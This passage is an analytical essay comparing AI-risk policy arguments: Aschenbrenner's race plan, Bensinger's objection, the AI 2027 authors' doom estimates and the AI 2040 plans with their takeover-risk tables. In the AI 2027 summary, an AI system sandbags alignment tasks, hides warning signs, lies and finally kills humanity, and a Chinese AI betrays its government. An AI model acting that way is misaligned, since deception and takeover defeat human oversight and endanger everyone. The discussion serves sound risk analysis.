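Most of his recommendations aim to gain more time within that year. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, compares a lead of two months with a lead of two years. With two months, he thinks, the United States would almost certainly rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of losing. With two years, it could use part of the lead ("cashing in," as he puts it) to stop for six months in the middle or to move computing power from making its systems smarter to making them safe.

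The lead also has a military purpose. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition had weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons.

Situational Awareness puts security first, because a rival could catch up by stealing a model's weights and could then ignore the original developer's precautions. It predicted that American companies would leak their key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they locked down their laboratories. It also calls for a huge expansion of American electricity production, so that companies build the largest data centres in the United States and not in Middle Eastern dictatorships that offer easy money.

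He then expects the government to take charge. He stresses that *The Project*, the chapter on this, is mainly a prediction. By 2027 or 2028, the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would pay for trillions of dollars of chips and power, and the arrangement would resemble a defence contract. But he also argues for a government project. He says private companies can't withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command the most powerful weapon in the world. Companies racing one another would also find it hard to agree to use their lead for safety work. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a crisis in which the facts change every week. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is close to praying.

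Arms control comes last in Aschenbrenner's plan, and he calls an early safety treaty with China "fanciful". He explains why in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, published alongside the essay. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals from around 60,000 warheads to 10,000, neither could gain much by cheating, because a few thousand extra bombs wouldn't have changed the balance of power. If they had agreed on zero, a single hidden bomb would have changed it. He argues that an agreement to slow down on the brink of AGI would be like an agreement on zero, because whoever broke it might win everything with a three-month lead.

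He would therefore offer China a deal only once both sides can see that the United States will win. China would get a promise of non-interference, a share of the benefits and a permitted ratio of computing power. In return, it would give up the race and accept limits on dangerous uses.

Patel objects that AI should be easier to police than bombs, since big data centres are visible from space, use enormous amounts of power and can't be moved. If one side cheated, the other could destroy its data centre with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner agrees that data centres are vulnerable but finds this alarming, because the losing side would be tempted to strike first. The United States might have to protect its own by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he calls a terrible option. He doesn't really answer the point about visibility. He also suggests that opposing AIs could enforce a ratio of computing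 power after America has won, but it isn't obvious why a similar arrangement couldn't work earlier.

In his conclusion, *Parting Thoughts*, he rejects both "calls to indefinitely pause AI" and the enthusiasts' denial that there is any danger. He says the risks are "manageable", but not by improvising. He opposes any pause that would give up the lead, though he is prepared to delay for six months at a critical moment if the lead is large enough to allow it.

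Two years after the essay, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that, as of 21 May 2026, most of its claims about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of its political claims had not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in spending, and no coalition of democracies had formed, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Investors had funded the build-out without waiting for the government project that was supposed to make it safe.

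### Whether the estimate fits the policy

Aschenbrenner's recommendation is consistent with his 5 percent estimate. He resembles the invented person at 5 percent who would race unless they were at least 77 percent confident that a slowdown would hold, and he thinks a good enough treaty is unlikely. He can therefore conclude that America should race without relying on his growth model.

The 5 percent is harder to reconcile with what he says about the race. How well a race goes depends on whether the United States secures the lead he wants. If the risk of catastrophe were 3 percent with a comfortable lead and 20 percent in a neck-and-neck race, he would have to be about 88 percent sure of getting the lead for the average to be 5 percent. Yet he told Patel that the companies probably wouldn't lock down their secrets, and that "we're probably going to live in the bad world". If the chance of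 getting the lead were one in three, the average would be about 14 percent.

These risk figures are hypothetical, and he could keep the average at 5 percent by holding that even a tight race is only slightly dangerous. But he describes a tight race as the greatest peril mankind will ever have faced. His estimate may have risen by 2024, as one would expect if he had stopped doubting that AGI would arrive. Much of his dread may also concern wars and weapons that would kill millions of people but leave humanity able to recover, which don't count toward p(doom). Or he may make the danger sound worse than he believes it is, to alert officials. The first two explanations probably both play a part.

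Aschenbrenner could have quadrupled his estimate and still recommended racing. Suppose the risk is 20 percent from racing and 8 percent under a slowdown that holds, and the slowdown has a one in ten chance of holding. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a failed attempt would add less than about 1.3 percentage points to the risk of racing. Aschenbrenner thinks America could lose its lead if the attempt failed, and he clearly considers that much worse than a 1.3-point increase in risk. His recommendation depends much more on his low opinion of treaties than on his low p(doom).

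That argument is strong against stopping first and hoping that China stops too, but weaker against negotiating. If the United States proposed terms while it kept guarding its laboratories and building data centres, failed talks would leave it roughly where it started, and even a one in ten chance of success would be worth having. If Aschenbrenner is right about cheating, nobody should rely on an early treaty without very good verification, but he doesn't show that seeking one would be a mistake.

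### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He responded to the essay soon after it came out and agreed with much of it. He too thought that superintelligence was more likely 5 to 15 years away than 50, that it could kill everyone, and that the companies developing it needed far better security. He disagreed about whether anyone could learn to control it in time.

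Aschenbrenner's plan is designed for futures in which researchers can align vastly superhuman AI within a few years. If they can't, the United States wins the race and everyone dies. Bensinger considers this second case much more likely, and thinks people could still survive it if governments banned the technology. In his view, Aschenbrenner gives up on the more likely case to do better in the less likely one.

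Bensinger also objects that the plan needs too many things to go right. Researchers would have to make several breakthroughs on a tight schedule, in a field that has progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. A large bureaucracy would have to make correct technical decisions under great pressure. The forecasts would also have to be right, since the United States couldn't keep its monopoly if superintelligence needed much less computing power than Aschenbrenner thinks. A ban would require less of governments, which forbid things all the time. Bensinger would have the United States lead an alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans. If some governments weren't yet convinced, countries could start by confining the most advanced development to a few monitored data centres, under the same rules for every country that joined. He saw little sign in 2024 that China's leaders wanted a race,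 and feared that America would create one by announcing it.

Aschenbrenner argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise that whoever gets it first will dominate. But a government that believed nobody could control superintelligence would have no reason to race for it. The prospects for a treaty therefore depend partly on how hard officials think alignment is, and a convincing demonstration that current methods fail would make one more likely. Aschenbrenner treats the race as more or less fixed, whatever researchers find out.

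Aschenbrenner could best reply that a ban might not save the futures Bensinger cares about. If China or anyone else would break the ban, those futures are lost under either plan, so the United States doesn't sacrifice them by racing. This reply depends on Aschenbrenner being right about treaties.

Aschenbrenner could also reply that the division into two kinds of future is too neat. Alignment might be possible but take a year or two longer than the race allows, and the lead is meant to provide that time. He told Patel that the project might need to hold back for three months, or put 90 percent of its computing power into automated alignment research. In *Situational Awareness* he suggests a possible red line, that developers should always be able to read an AI's reasoning and trust that it is the real reasoning. A country that was certain of winning would also be well placed to make everyone,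 including itself, stop. Aschenbrenner doesn't propose using the deal with China that way, but nothing in the plan rules it out.

It is less clear that anyone would use the lead for safety. Patel asks why generals and national security advisers, who know little about alignment, would handle these decisions well. "They might not," Aschenbrenner answers. He hopes that scientists will make the danger obvious and that a free society will then respond. If the evidence is ambiguous, he says, a margin of safety is even more valuable. But ambiguous evidence is also the easiest to ignore. In the same interview he recalls that OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to long-term safety research and didn't keep the promise, because something else was always more urgent. He blames this kind of failure largely on commercial competition, which a government project would avoid, though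 it would still face competition with China until very late.

If alignment takes ten years, a two-year lead isn't enough. Aschenbrenner offers little for that case, and Bensinger's criticism seems right there. How much that criticism counts against the plan depends on how probable such futures are. Someone who gives them a 5% chance can reasonably accept that the plan would fail in them in order to avoid a Chinese victory, but someone who thinks they are more likely than not can't, unless they are also sure that a ban would fail.

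### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner launched his fund at the same time as the essay, with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as a $1.5 billion hedge fund. Soon after the essay appeared, Lawfare pointed out that he was raising money based on its thesis, and that this incentive to talk up AI called for close scrutiny.

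The fund is good evidence that he means what he says about timing, but poor evidence about his p(doom). He told Patel that it would bet on AGI and superintelligence arriving before the end of the decade and would not do well if he was wrong. But investors can collect only if they survive, and what they own doesn't affect whether they do, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent could sensibly buy the same shares as someone who puts it at 5 percent. He expects property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence and plans for his capital to matter in the 2030s, which suggests that he gives a fairly orderly future decent odds.

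He also has a financial interest in the policy. A long pause would probably hurt the fund, while the build-out he recommends should help it. His interest predates the fund. He mentions in *Parting Thoughts* that he made a large leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, the year he wrote down the 5 percent. He says he became an investor mainly because people inside the AI companies can't speak freely and he wanted to be able to.

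## AI 2027: a forecast of catastrophe without a recommended policy

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, recommends no policy, even though Kokotajlo's p(doom) of about 70 percent might seem to call for a halt. His figure is roughly fourteen times the one Aschenbrenner gave in 2023, but the comparison is inexact because the two figures cover different outcomes.

### The authors' own probabilities

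In June 2024, the New York Times reported Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70 percent probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He repeated the figure in April 2025 in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a conversation he and Alexander had with Patel, and called it "infamously high". He explained it by listing what has to go right. In his view, the United States has to find a middle course between slowing down and racing ahead. If it simply slows down, China takes the lead, which he also considers a terrible future. If it races as fast as it can, it loses control of its AI systems. Meanwhile, the powerful people involved have to agree to share power and then spread it more widely. Otherwise he expects a "horrifying dictatorship or oligarchy".

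So the 70 percent seems to cover permanent rule by a few people as well as a misaligned takeover. He didn't give a date for it.

A list of requirements like this can produce a high p(doom) even if each one is fairly likely to be met. If three things have to go right, and each has a two in three chance once the earlier ones have gone right, the probability of a good outcome is only about 30 percent. Cappelen and his colleagues instead assume that one successful protection is enough, which makes a low estimate easier to reach. High and low estimates may differ partly because people divide up the problem differently.

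In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how likely he thought a good future was. He answered "30% or so, 25%". He had just described a good future as one with great abundance and strong rights for everyone, so the remaining 70 to 75 percent could include futures that fall short of that without being existential catastrophes. He also told her not to take the number very seriously, since he had no detailed model behind it.

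Alexander told Patel that his p(doom) was "more like 20%" and the lowest on the team. He isn't convinced that ordinary training will fail to produce aligned AI. He also expects companies to ask their AI systems to solve alignment, and thinks even misaligned systems would work on it because they would want to control their successors. He is unsure whether a solution would come before people lost control, so he thinks things could well turn out all right.

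He was careful to say that his figure leaves out oligarchy, and that the 80 percent of futures in which people survive include many he would hate. If a quarter of those futures ended in permanent oligarchy, his probability on a broader definition like Kokotajlo's would be 40 percent. The quarter is invented, but it shows that the two men may disagree by a good deal less than 50 points. (Alexander gave a second 20 percent in the same interview, for the chance that AI progresses as fast as it does in the scenario. That one has nothing to do with doom.)

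| Author | Date | Stated probability | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None given |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | About 70% | "P(doom)", apparently including dictatorship or oligarchy | None given |
| Kokotajlo | Second half of 2025 | 25–30% | A good future | None given |
| Alexander | April 2025 | About 20% | "P(doom)", excluding oligarchy | None given |
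| Larsen | – | No figure found | – | – |
| Lifland | – | No figure found | – | – |
| Dean | – | No figure found | – | – |

Alexander's remark about being the lowest implies that Larsen, Lifland and Dean were all above 20 percent in April 2025, provided they had the same outcome in mind, but not how far above. Larsen's comment in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo" fits a high estimate but is too vague to convert into a percentage.

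The missing time span matters less for Kokotajlo than for most people, because he expects AGI soon. He told Rodriguez he saw an 80 or 90 percent chance of its arriving within about ten years. If his 70 percent chance of catastrophe covered only those years, catastrophe would have to follow in 78 to 88 percent of the cases in which AGI arrived. With no deadline, that figure could be somewhat lower.

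### One vote and two endings

The two endings of *AI 2027* branch from a decision in the autumn of 2027, when a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are at work. The safety team suspects it of sabotage. It gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that read its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. This evidence isn't proof, and a Chinese company is only two months behind.

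In the race ending, the company makes a shallow fix and carries on. The warning signs disappear because the AI systems have learned to hide them. The government, fearing China, gives the systems more and more control over the economy and the military, until the systems no longer need to pretend. They then "kill all the people," as Kokotajlo told Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

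In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, ask them the same questions, and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut it down and build Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. This makes Safer-1 much less useful than Agent-4, speeding up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. But researchers can now see how their training goes wrong, and by January 2028 they have an aligned successor.

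OpenBrain loses its lead in the process. To compensate, the president closes down the other leading American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. Then the race resumes. American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but they agree on nothing because neither side trusts the other to comply. The United States has superintelligence by April. The two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty, concluded in July, in which the misaligned Chinese system secretly betrays its own government.

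So the endings differ mainly in a few months of safety work and in whether that work succeeds. Neither ending has the two governments agreeing to slow down before superintelligence arrives. The slowdown ending is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to a treaty, because the leading American project uses its lead to work on alignment and then wins the race.

Whether this ending is a good one depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. The committee still controls the AI systems at the end, and AI 2027 describes it as plausible that its members give up this power, but also that they keep it forever. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, sum up the possible outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is far from "utopia (sort of)". If the committee kept its power, Kokotajlo's 70 percent would probably include that outcome, but Alexander's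 20 percent would not.

### "Not a safe plan"

AI 2027 has a notice at the branch point headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". In it, the authors write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", though they think choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race. At the end of the story they add that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and that "It does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for." Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, "This is not a safe plan. This is not a responsible plan," and described the ending as one in which humanity gets quite lucky.

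AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. For the second, they assumed that things turned out acceptably and looked for the smallest change to the story that could lead there. Readers therefore can't take the two endings as equally likely, or the hopeful one as a policy recommendation.

The disclaimers didn't persuade some critics. They argued that a story with one button for a good ending and another for a bad one encourages readers to want whatever leads to the good one, including the centralisation of computing power under the White House. This seems a fair criticism of the presentation, since an official who read only the story could easily conclude that a committee and a short delay would be enough. People who worry more than Kokotajlo does objected instead that the good ending is implausible. In *Thoughts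 on AI 2027*, an admiring review hosted by MIRI, where Bensinger works, the reviewer considers the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other.

AI 2027 nevertheless favours slowing down at the branch point, which is its only policy judgement that bears directly on the choice between racing and slowing. With a two-month lead and strong but inconclusive evidence of misalignment, it favours stopping to investigate. It doesn't state how much this would reduce the risk.

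### Why a forecast came first

In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario that ran to 2026. He deleted its last chapter because he found what came next too confusing. *AI 2027* was meant to continue the story to superintelligence. Alexander told Patel that people hear executives promise superintelligence within five years, look at today's chatbots and conclude that it's crazy, so the team wanted to describe the steps in between. The introduction to the PDF edition says that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path.

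*AI 2027* recommends no policy. "This is an epistemic project," Kokotajlo told Patel, meaning that he and his co-authors were trying to work out what would happen. He added that they had plenty of opinions about what to do but were saving them for later work. A footnote that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* gives one reason to separate predictions from recommendations, which is that some people mix them in the hope that the prediction will fulfil itself. The authors insist that they are not doing this and hope the events never happen.

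Besides predicting accurately, the authors hoped to change what readers would do. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that part of the motivation was "to sort of wake up the world". A warning works better if people believe it, and people are more likely to believe forecasters who aren't promoting a policy. But AI 2027 leaves most readers to work out for themselves what they should do.

In 2026 Kokotajlo gave Lawfare another argument for writing scenarios. He said that anyone with a plan should play it out step by step, because plans often fail when examined this way. People who have no plan and expect to muddle through should do the same, he said, and he suggested that AI 2027 may show what muddling through looks like. Aschenbrenner had earlier described his own approach to alignment as muddling through.

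### What Kokotajlo and Alexander favoured in 2025

They did discuss policy in interviews, and in April 2025 they mostly asked for openness. Kokotajlo told Patel that he had once believed in a strategy much like Aschenbrenner's, but no longer expected the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. He thought that even with a lead of three to six months, the company would probably carry on, because many of its staff considered misalignment a minor problem they were already fixing.

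He also thought secrecy would leave the hardest technical problem to perhaps ten alignment experts inside one company. He wanted 100 to 500 experts, spread over several companies and nonprofits, who could check one another's work. So he thought companies should tell the public when AI systems have taken over their research, and publish the goals and rules they train their systems to follow. If a company kept any of those rules secret, an independent party should review what it had left out. Employees should be free to discuss their forecasts, and whistleblowers should have legal protection. Alexander liked the idea of making companies publish their reasons for thinking a system is safe, but suspected that companies would write these only for show.

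Kokotajlo had changed his mind about nationalisation more than once. By 2025 he was in favour of it, though uncertain, having opposed it three years earlier, when he trusted the companies more. He said the difficulty was that the government lacks the expertise and the companies lack the right incentives.

By the time he spoke to Rodriguez, he was clearer about international policy. He wanted domestic rules on how companies build AI, and deals between countries to apply similar rules everywhere. In the war games the team ran while researching the scenario, players representing the United States and China usually wanted a deal, but fear that the other side would cheat in a hidden data centre stopped them from making one.

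He therefore wanted much more money for verification hardware. The simplest agreement to check would require nearly all chips to be turned off, since inspectors can confirm that they are cold, but this would be extremely expensive. With a device that showed what a chip is doing, governments could instead ban the training of certain systems and let people keep using existing ones. The device would also have to avoid leaking state secrets. Inspectors wouldn't need to find every chip, as long as any hidden data centre was small compared with the ones they could monitor.

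### Should they have called for a halt?

These proposals look mild beside a 70 percent chance of disaster. Soon after publication, a reader asked the team what would make it call publicly for a pause, and complained that people who took the forecast seriously were reacting with despair instead of action. The team answered that it was planning recommendations for governments and companies, and might agree with a pause, depending on what the reader meant by "pause".

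That last point is a better reply than it may sound. Kokotajlo's 70 percent is an overall forecast, but he told Rodriguez that he didn't expect international regulation to slow AI down, so the forecast must mostly cover futures in which the race continues. His estimate of R, the risk from racing, is therefore probably about 70 percent or a little more. Whether he should want a halt then depends on the kind of halt.

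If the United States stopped alone, Kokotajlo would expect China to take the lead, and he had no reason to think its AI would be better aligned. In AI 2027, China's AI is worse aligned. Even if a unilateral halt held perfectly, it could leave the world in nearly as much danger, like the hypothetical slowdown that cut the risk only from 70 to 68 percent. A verified deal with China could be more like the hypothetical one that cut it from 70 to 30 percent, which was worth attempting even with a 12 percent chance of holding. Someone with Kokotajlo's p(doom) could sensibly reject a unilateral halt and work hard for a verified deal, which is roughly what he did. This explains why he cared so much about chips that inspectors can check.

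His co-authors might have found it harder to sign a joint demand. Alexander thought people had "a pretty good chance of surviving", and both of them would have had to endorse any recommendation to halt. Their different estimates needn't have prevented an agreement, since someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent can still have good reason to slow down, but they would also have had to agree about China, verification and alignment.

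The complaint is stronger as an objection to the delay. The team published its plan, which calls for a verified slowdown, in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the scenario came out was 2028, so by his own estimate at least a third of the remaining time had passed by then. The team could have said in a paragraph that it favoured a verified international deal and would explain later how it would work. Instead, it pointed readers to an op-ed for "a taste" of its views. About a million people visited the site in its first weeks, and most of them presumably didn't read the op-ed. Kokotajlo could answer that he was working out the details of a complicated agreement and that an unworkable plan would have helped nobody, but the team didn't need those details to say what it favoured.

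### When the timelines moved

The team's timelines can change without its members becoming more or less worried, though critics often treat the two changes as the same. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will come eventually, gives it an 85 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks catastrophe would follow in 80 percent of cases. She then puts the risk of an AGI catastrophe by 2035 at 68 percent. If she lowers the chance of arrival by 2035 to 60 percent, that risk falls to 48 percent, but her probability that a catastrophe ever happens stays at 80 percent unless she also thinks people would use the extra years well.

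When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but it was not their median estimate. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2029, mainly because the team had improved its forecasting model. He also mentioned two studies by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. One found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every six months, which gave him a trend to extrapolate. The other found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed they were working faster. He took this as a sign that people inside the AI companies were overestimating how much AI already helped them.

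In late 2025 the team published a new forecast of AI capabilities, which put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presents this as a delay to catastrophe, but also notes that the forecast gave no guess of when AI might destroy humanity.

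Then the estimates shortened again. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that AI coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than its members expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable a system must be to take over a company's coding. He had thought it would need to succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the task length to one year, which brings the milestone closer.

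His p(doom) shows no matching rise and fall. It was 70 percent in both June 2024 and April 2025, and his answer to Rodriguez later in 2025 implies about the same or slightly more, although his median for AGI had moved back a year. People were still attributing 70 percent to him in 2026, but that doesn't show that he had reconsidered the figure after either of the later changes.

He does seem to think that delay helps. He told Rodriguez that each year that AI systems keep reasoning in readable English is good news, and that companies have longer to study deception because it appeared earlier than he had predicted. His estimate might therefore have fallen a little as his timelines lengthened. But he gives the number to the nearest five or ten points and calls it a rough impression, so a shift of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

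## AI 2040: the same team's estimates for each policy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the policy recommendation that *AI 2027* had lacked. The team also estimated the risk of a misaligned takeover under most of the policies it considered. These estimates offer an unusually good way to check how much a recommendation depends on its authors' pessimism.

The recommendation is written as another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, though press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). Their co-authors are Lifland, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, who is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Alexander rewrote some passages but isn't a co-author this time, because he wrote less than before and wanted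 more freedom to discuss the result, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" and, in its subtitle, "the least bad plan we currently know of". The authors decided that the American government in the story would make good choices, but the consequences of those choices are predictions. Everyone else has to behave believably, and America's rivals cheat when they expect to gain from it. The line between recommendation and prediction isn't always clear, and one objection collected in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that the scenario mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. For example, the government in the story pays Americans a much larger share of the wealth from AI than it gives foreigners. Kokotajlo says this is a guess about politics, and that in the long run he would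 want the shares to be equal.

### Five policies

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and the new president has to choose a policy in 2029, when AI is close to automating AI research.

Plan D is to keep racing. AI companies automate their own research as fast as they can and spend a small share of their resources, but at least 1 percent, on safety. The authors call a plan that spends less than that Plan E. AI takes over coding in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives about a year later. Kokotajlo says the D stands for "do nothing" or "default".

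Under Plan C, the United States still races China but uses part of its lead to work on safety. The president tries to negotiate first, but the talks fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company then pauses until its competitors catch up and China gets close. *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the scenario. Lifland distinguishes this version, in which a company slows itself down by at least a month, from one he calls C+, in which domestic regulation slows everyone in the country by at least two months. Plan C is the closest of the five plans to what Aschenbrenner proposed, though he hoped for a longer lead.

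Plan B adds sabotage of China's AI programme to lengthen the American lead. The US government also merges the big American projects into one that the president ultimately controls, and spends the extra time on safety. The authors have "complicated feelings" about this plan. It might gain more time than Plan C, but it could start a war, and they fear that officials would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. In their scenario, cyberattacks lead to physical attacks, and by 2031 the president's advisers are pressing for a choice between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

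Plan S, for "shut it all down", is a worldwide halt to AI development. Companies may keep running the AI systems they already have, but nobody may train better ones or look for better algorithms. China agrees, and by the end of 2030 the halt covers 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. Secret projects still appear, but most computer scientists come to shun AI research, much as biologists shun human cloning, and progress slows to a tenth of its earlier speed or less.

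Plan A is a verified slowdown. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are and send inspectors to each other's data centres. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing power. Meanwhile, training stops and technicians install devices that can show whether anybody has restarted it. Other countries join, and in 2030 research begins again under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety. Companies publish nearly all their research, though their customers' conversations stay private. Competitors in many countries catch up as a result, so no company or government has a monopoly on the best AI. Governments also make sure they can undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapses.

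A deal that lasts several years would leave the world with many more chips than before, so a renewed race would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two ways to apply the fourth principle and prevent this, and would use both. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking anyone's home territory. The staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be seized. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, doubts that the two governments would stay willing to carry out this threat. Kokotajlo takes the worry seriously, and says he would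 also be "very happy" with a version that bans new data centres and lets algorithms improve instead.

In AI 2040, AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and governments then stop it from getting smarter while researchers work on alignment. They allow a careful move to superintelligence in 2040. This pace is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone, and within a few years most Americans no longer have jobs and live on a government dividend funded by fees on chips and robots. So the authors want to hold AI at a level they think people can control, not stop it, even though several of them think a race would probably end in takeover.

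### Lifland's comparison

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. He assumed that the government attempts each plan starting in early 2029, and gave his median estimate across good and bad ways of carrying it out. Larsen, Kokotajlo, Dean, Greenblatt and Lifland also each estimated how likely the plans are to happen. Hamamoto sets out the figures. The takeover risks below are 100 percent minus Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover.

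| Plan | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Five authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
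| C: a company burns its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S has no row, and the authors count its odds under "other".

Lifland's estimates are for attempting each plan, so the 28 percent for Plan A should already account for deals that collapse. In the earlier inequality, 28 percent is the total risk of choosing the slowdown, qS + (1 − q)B, and the 75 percent for Plan D is R, the risk of racing. By these numbers, trying Plan A is much safer than racing, and the comparison doesn't require a separate estimate of how likely the deal is to hold.

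If a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk of takeover falls by 0.47 percentage points, a hundredth of the difference between the 75% risk under Plan D and the 28% risk under Plan A. The chance of a great future rises by 0.32 points. Moving the same point from Plan D to C+ lowers takeover risk by only 0.20 points, but domestic regulation is presumably easier to get than a treaty with China. If the same effort could move three points from Plan D to C+, takeover risk would fall by 0.60 points, and campaigners should prefer that to a one-point gain for Plan A.

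This arithmetic may be slightly off, because the policy may not be the only cause of the gap between the plans. A government that adopted Plan A would probably have seen alarming evidence about AI or be unusually competent. If it had seen alarming evidence, alignment might be harder than average in the futures where Plan A happens, and the policy's effect would be larger than the gap. If it was unusually competent, it might also have managed a race better than most governments, and the policy's effect would be smaller than the gap.

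Plan A does better than Plan D largely because it allows much more safety work. Under Plan D, Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work and 500,000 chip-years of computing, measured in Nvidia H100s. Under Plan A, he expects a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years. That much computing depends on the economic boom, since it requires tens of billions of chips by the mid-2030s. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 percent economic growth in a single year. If he is right, researchers would have far less computing for safety than Lifland assumes, though AI would also be advancing in a less frantic world.

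Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. That seems the right way to read the estimates. He also helped write Plan A, which comes out best, so the table is better evidence of what he believes than of how well the plan would work.

Under Plan A, Lifland estimates a 72 percent chance that people avoid an AI takeover but only a 42 percent chance of a great future. The 30-point difference covers futures that could range from a dictator with obedient AI to a decent but disappointing world. If people avoid takeover, the chance of a great future is about 58 percent under Plan A and 40 percent under Plan D, so by his estimates Plan A also helps with problems other than misalignment.

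### Different risks, one recommendation

The authors disagree about how dangerous the alternatives are. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under a Plan C slowdown at about 20 percent, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70 percent.

| Author | Takeover risk under Plan C | Takeover risk under Plan D | Odds that Plan D happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | About 70% | – | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | About 70% | 90% | 30% |
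| Lifland | About 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Dean | About 50% | – | 30% |
| Halstead | About 33% | – | – |
| Greenblatt | About 20% | 45% | 28% |

The Plan C figures come from the main text of *AI 2040*, which gives Lifland's estimate as about 50 percent, slightly below the 55 and 60 percent in his own supplement. This difference shows how rough the numbers are, but it is far smaller than the gap between his estimate and Greenblatt's or Kokotajlo's.

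All six nevertheless recommend Plan A. The five who gave individual figures for it put its takeover risk between 19 and 30 percent, a much narrower range than for the plans they reject. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove at least 60 percentage points of risk by Kokotajlo's estimates and at least 15 by Greenblatt's. Although Greenblatt thinks people would be slightly more likely than not to keep control of AI even in a race, and Kokotajlo thinks they almost certainly wouldn't, both have a strong reason to want the deal, because even 15 points is a large reduction in risk.

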